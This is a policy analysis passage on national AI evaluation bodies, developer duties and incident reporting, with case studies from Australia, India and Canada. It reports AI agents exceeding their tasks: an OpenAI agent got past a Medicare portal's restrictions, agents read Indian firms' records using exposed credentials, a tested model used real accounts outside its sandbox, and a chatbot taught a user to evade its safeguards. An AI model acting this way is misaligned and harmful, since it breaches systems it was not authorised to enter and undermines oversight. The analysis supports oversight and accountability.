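The jurisdictions that have done most about evaluation fall into four groups:

- The EU places a binding duty on the developer.
- Britain, Canada and Japan have their own evaluators, who test models with the developer's agreement.
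- India and Singapore publish methods and recommendations, and mostly leave it to others to apply them.
- Australia and the UAE depend on bodies that already have power over a company for other reasons, such as a central bank that licenses it or a department that buys from it.

Eleven jurisdictions have set up an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings against a developer. The British, Canadian and Indian institutes can advise and publish but cannot order a company to change a model. This further weakens recognition, because a state that fully accepted a foreign institute's finding would still be accepting only advice.

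The EU and Korea do not cover the same models either. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, although the developer can contest this. Korea's threshold is ten times higher, and the model must also meet two other conditions. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall into the EU's strictest class but outside Korea's, so its developer would have to carry out an evaluation for the EU that has no equivalent in Korean law.

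The mapping covers what legal texts require, but practice can be stricter. Japanese companies tend to treat a ministry's guidance as an order, according to an expert interviewed for the study. In the UAE, a bank can lose its licence for ignoring the central bank's guidance on AI. The mapping also leaves out defence and national security rules, which are often unpublished and could give a government more access to models than its AI laws suggest. Its counts of provisions are a poor measure of how strong the requirements are, because it generally treats each section of a document as one provision, however demanding or vague.

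### Rules for deployment or duties on developers

The policy analyst Anton Leicht argues that countries without frontier developers should concentrate on how people and organisations use AI within their borders. As Schwab and colleagues summarise his argument, the EU's attempt to regulate developers has faltered. The EU has repeatedly delayed parts of its AI Act, and enforcement against American companies is politically fragile. International agreements cannot bind a US government that regards control over domestic AI development as a strategic necessity. He also thinks Europe can no longer spread its technology rules abroad as it once did, because AI attracts too much political attention.

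The events of 2026 support much of this, since the Commission lost its access to Mythos through a single American order. A state has far more control over how its own ministries, banks and hospitals use AI. Many jurisdictions already focus on such use, since most of the rules in the mapping apply to those who buy, deploy or distribute AI.

The argument for duties on developers is that their training data and safety training largely determine whether a model can produce sexual images of children or help someone attack a network. The benefits ministry can limit what its own clerks do with the model, but it cannot stop a criminal in another country from using the same model against it. Without information from the developer, the ministry also does not know how well the model could help that criminal.

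Researchers disagree about how far one jurisdiction's duties on AI developers help others. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and give full safety documents only to European customers, because documents cost little to vary between markets. If so, an Indian ministry gains little from European law. They also cite another study's argument that many measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, and that the European version would become the standard elsewhere because maintaining a separate model for each market would be expensive. Both could be right about different duties. A requirement to train a model to refuse certain requests probably benefits every customer, but the AI Office may never share the reports it receives.

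Leicht's priorities seem right as a first step for a single country of moderate size, because it can enforce rules on deployment at home. Those rules do not work well without evidence about the model, but government purchasing can make developers supply some of it. Leicht distinguishes purchasing rules that demand evidence from those that favour domestic suppliers, and he regards the latter as the beginning of harmful protectionism. Japan's 2026 guideline for buying generative AI demands evidence. Suppliers must complete test requirements before release, and the government checks again after a major model update. The guideline binds only companies that want to sell to the state, but it deals directly with the problem of updates.

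Purchasing rules would also give a foreign evaluation a defined role in a domestic decision. The benefits ministry could require a report from UK AISI or another evaluator, proof that the report covers the version on offer, and local test results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that the British accreditation service certify private firms that meet a high standard of evaluation, at first for critical infrastructure. National accreditation bodies already accept one another's accreditations in other fields, so a foreign government might one day accept that a British firm is competent without having to accept every result it produces.

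Such rules are weakest for the most dangerous capabilities. A company that withholds its strongest model from sale doesn't have to meet any buyer's conditions for it, and a developer that publishes open weights may not be selling to the government. In these cases, a state would need the producer state, or a market as large as the EU, to be willing to enforce duties on developers.

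## Incidents that cross borders

Evaluators do most of their work before or soon after a model's release, but the model can cause harm for as long as someone runs it, so a government also needs to know when a foreign system has done damage on its territory. In 2026 Australia and India learned only from the developers that AI agents had entered systems in their countries. Canada learned after a mass shooting that OpenAI had closed the killer's account months earlier without calling the police.

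### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's Medicare health insurance, has an online portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics. On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got past the portal's restrictions and opened non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents a minister released on 23 November, gives the date as 19 June because it was already early morning in eastern Australia. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had earlier failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

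OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The agent saw aggregate health statistics and internal file names, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Services Australia searched its own logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI reported, and the government called the impact minor.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
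| 18 June | The agent opens the files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the incident during a review of past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address where the public can report security flaws |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline |
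| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it |
| 6 October | OpenAI answers questions at a parliamentary hearing |

The notice came 84 days after the breach. For the first 55 days, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for 29 days before telling the agency. Australia caused part of the later delay. Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low", and its security chief had not contacted the Australian institute when a minister's aide asked about it on 19 September. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, a week before the formal notice.

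At the hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting anyone, but now thought it better to give partial information early. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company was using about 7,000 GPUs to search 50 petabytes of its own records, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and had told over 100 organisations worldwide about incidents. A developer that spent less on searching would have found fewer incidents to report.

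### What earlier tests could have shown Australia

No earlier evaluation is known to have covered the agent's behaviour. The published accounts don't name the model, so Australian officials could not have matched it to a British or American report even if one existed. Cyber evaluators tell a model to attack, but the Medicare agent had an ordinary research task, so a useful evaluation would have tested whether it stopped when a website refused its request.

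UK AISI accidentally got some evidence on that question in July. Schwab and colleagues report that it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people in ten evaluation runs. In one case, according to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol used real accounts and services outside the simulated network, although the task did not require it. The institute noticed the activity on 28 July. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute has since been building real-time monitoring that should block such agents.

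These results arrived about six weeks after the Medicare breach, too late to prevent it. They could still have helped Australia, which had agreed in May to share research findings with UK AISI. A warning at the end of July that OpenAI's models sometimes left their assigned tasks would have given Australian agencies a reason to search their logs more than a month before OpenAI wrote to them.

### Intrusions into Indian firms

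On 15 October CERT-In published an advisory on AI agents after several developers told it that their models had reached the live systems of Indian organisations during research and evaluation on the internet. *AI agents accessed Indian firms' records without authorisation* (Aryan, 2026) reports that the agents used credentials the organisations had left exposed to read business records, including personal data and confidential material. None of the organisations had noticed.

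The sources for these facts differ in strength:

- CERT-In stands behind the main account, which is that agents exceeded their tasks, read the records and went undetected. It learned this from the developers.
- An unnamed senior official told The Indian Express' *IT, finance firms among targets of rogue Anthropic, OpenAI agents* that the models came from OpenAI and Anthropic and that most of the victims were in IT and financial services. The two companies and the ministry did not respond to the newspaper.
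- Nobody has published the number of firms or records. CERT-In also left out the names of the victims and models, as Financial Express' *How rogue AI agents accessed Indian business records* notes.

One of the victims was an IT company in Noida, near Delhi, that did back-office work for an American company. The agents reached the Indian firm's systems while working with information from the American company. Neither company's choice of data centre would have prevented this, because the agents came in over an ordinary business connection. The Indian firm may have had no contract with the AI developer, in which case it could not have relied on the notice clauses that a ministry can write into its own purchase contracts.

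The official said the damage was limited because the developers raised the alarm in time. This assessment is preliminary and relies heavily on the developers' own account. CERT-In also observed agents finding and using the same exposed credential in separate operations, so at least one weakness stayed open after an agent first used it.

CERT-In did find a separate criminal campaign through its own searches. The attackers used freely available AI tools to attack Indian companies for money, and cut the time between breaking in and doing damage from several days to a few hours. Such damage is easier to notice than an agent that only reads a file.

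The advisory names no model, so nobody outside CERT-In and the companies can say whether a foreign institute had tested the model involved. CERT-In's own experiments with Claude Mythos would not have helped, since they are meant to find flaws in Indian code.

Indian organisations must report a cyber incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it. The victims had noticed nothing, so the six hours could not start until the developers came forward. NDTV's *AI Agents Accessed Indian Firms' Data Without Permission, Government Says* reports that CERT-In now advises developers to tell it and the affected organisation promptly when an agent interacts with a real system. CERT-In also advises organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. A firm that kept its logs that long could still check them after a delay as long as Australia's.

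### The Tumbler Ridge dispute

In June 2025 OpenAI's monitoring flagged a ChatGPT account in Canada for violent content. Employees reviewed the conversations and considered calling the police. According to Infostart's Hungarian report *A kanadai hatóságok szerint az iskolai lövöldözést az OpenAI megakadályozhatta volna* (2026), OpenAI decided the case fell short of its threshold of an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm. It closed the account, but the user had a second one. On 10 February 2026 she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them children, and then killed herself. OpenAI employees contacted the police after they heard of the shooting.

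Canadian politicians disagreed about how to describe the failure. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said it looked as if OpenAI could have prevented the killings. Marc Miller, the federal culture minister, did not excuse the company but called the failure "fundamentally a human error", because the software had flagged the account and people decided not to report it. Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI vice-president, later said the company would have reported the account under its new, more flexible criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols*. OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct contact.

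O'Leary's statement is good evidence that the old threshold was too high for this case, even by OpenAI's current judgement, but it doesn't establish that a report would have prevented the shooting. *B.C. sues OpenAI* (Owen, 2026) reports that British Columbia filed a lawsuit in California in September, arguing that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the tragedy. The authorities already knew that the shooter had mental health problems, and it is hard to know what they would have done with a report of violent chats. A lower threshold would also send the police private conversations from many people who would never hurt anyone.

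The Canadian institute became involved afterwards. On 30 April Evan Solomon, the AI minister, qualified his earlier statement that the institute had access to all of OpenAI's protocols. Narcity's *Ottawa will wait for OpenAI info on Tumbler Ridge before regulating* reports that the institute and OpenAI were still settling what the company would hand over, including sensitive information about algorithms. Solomon said the government did not understand "the black box of their enforcement threshold" and wanted to see the information before making rules. The government does not appear to have published the institute's report.

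OpenAI had the shooter's conversations with the chatbot, and an American journalist made some of them public in September. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist found the chatbot had taught the shooter how to get around its safeguards. Evaluators could have caught that weakness if they had tried a similar conversation. But no test of the model would have covered the employees' decision not to call the police. To judge that decision, an institute has to see the company's protocols and a sample of the cases where it applied them.

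Canadian law probably did not require OpenAI to make the call. None of these accounts cites such a law, ministers threatened new rules, and in April they had not decided whether a planned online harms bill would cover chatbots.

### A record in Portugal

Canada's other case is the attempted break-in at Library and Archives Canada. Transluce found it in the records of Portugal's national web archive, which had logged 899 requests to the library's collection search. The Bosnian outlet RTV SLON, relaying Reuters, reports in *AI agenti pokušali pristupiti sistemima kanadske vlade* that the attempts took place on 28 May and 9 June and were simple and unsuccessful. The requests seemed to target divorce records from 1905 to 1911, according to *Kontrolden çıkan yapay zeka kamu sitesine saldırı girişiminde bulundu* in the Turkish magazine Ekonomist. Transluce told Canada on 28 September.

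The methods resembled those Transluce had linked to OpenAI's agents at about the same time, but Transluce did not have enough evidence to name the company. OpenAI said it was checking and had given the Canadian authorities some initial information. Canada's cyber agency had no sign that government systems had been compromised. This was the only case in which outsiders found the activity before the developer reported it, and they could do so only because a public archive in a third country had kept a record.

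### Whom a developer must tell

The duties to report incidents that existed in 2026 left most of these cases uncovered.

| Rule | Who must report | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities in the EU |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers of the largest models | Californian authorities |
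| India's cyber-incident rule | Indian organisations that notice an incident | CERT-In |
| Australia's data breach scheme | Organisations that hold personal information | The privacy regulator |

The EU's rule requires an American developer to report incidents to an authority in the EU, while California's requires a report only to a domestic authority. Neither rule requires a developer to tell the governments of Australia, India or Canada about harm in their countries.

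California ties its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents". An agent that reads a list of file names probably falls below that threshold. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison of the Californian and European rules that found three gaps. Developers have no duty to report near misses, nobody adds up related incidents that are each too small to count, and a case can't be escalated on the grounds that its harm would be irreversible. The second gap matters most here because OpenAI contacted more than 100 organisations, each of which saw at most one small incident.

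Elsewhere, Schwab and colleagues found, states mostly borrow their reporting rules from fields such as cybersecurity, so the duty to report falls on whoever the older rules covered. In India and Australia that is usually the organisation that holds the data. When an agent has been careful, that organisation is often the last to know about an incident, and it cannot report one it doesn't know about. The Australian scheme has another gap in this case, because the Medicare files apparently contained no personal information.

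Even where a duty to report applies, the report can come late. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* covered 165 data breaches that Services Australia reported to the privacy regulator between 2018 and 2025. The agency took 50 days or more to report 71 percent of them after learning of them. OpenAI's 29 days were quick by comparison, although the agency's breaches involved personal information and needed more checking.

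Developers have begun to set rules for themselves. Associated Press' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behaviour* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour on 17 September. An Australian official noted press reports that the company would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. If OpenAI had applied the 12-business-day limit from 12 August, Australians would have known by 28 August, but a foreign government cannot enforce the company's own deadlines. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident'* reports that, according to the company, the industry has no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning behaviour that developers did not intend.

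A government can go to court in the producer state instead, as British Columbia has done. California also sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) summarises the complaint. Such cases may force the company to hand over records, but only long after the harm.

### Australia's planned law

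On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, but it did not publish the review's findings. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the main recommendations. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting, with a deadline, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. It also recommended considering protections for companies that report incidents and near misses, and making it a crime for a developer to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from doing harm. Albanese promised a regulator with significant penalties and plans to bring a bill to Parliament in 2027.

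OpenAI will probably face no Australian penalty for the June breach. HeadTopics reports that it broke no current law. The federal police said they were not investigating because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether an existing offence might apply.

OpenAI and Anthropic both told the October hearing that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and Anthropic said it would already notify Australia within days. A reporting deadline that ran from the day the developer discovered an incident could have shortened the Medicare delay by at most 29 of the 84 days. OpenAI found the Medicare breach through a review of past runs that it began after the attack on Hugging Face in July. To shorten the other 55 days, the law would have to make developers monitor their agents as the agents work. The government is considering a duty to keep security controls in place throughout development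 and deployment, which could cover such monitoring.

The criminal offence could work against the reporting duty, because a company that fears prosecution has a reason to avoid examining its own logs closely. Protecting companies that report promptly would reduce that risk. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge, arguing that the companies are too rich for fines to deter them. Both kinds of penalty depend on somebody finding out about an incident that the developer has kept to itself, and Kwon conceded that this might not have happened in the Medicare case. Australian agencies would still need to keep and search their own logs.
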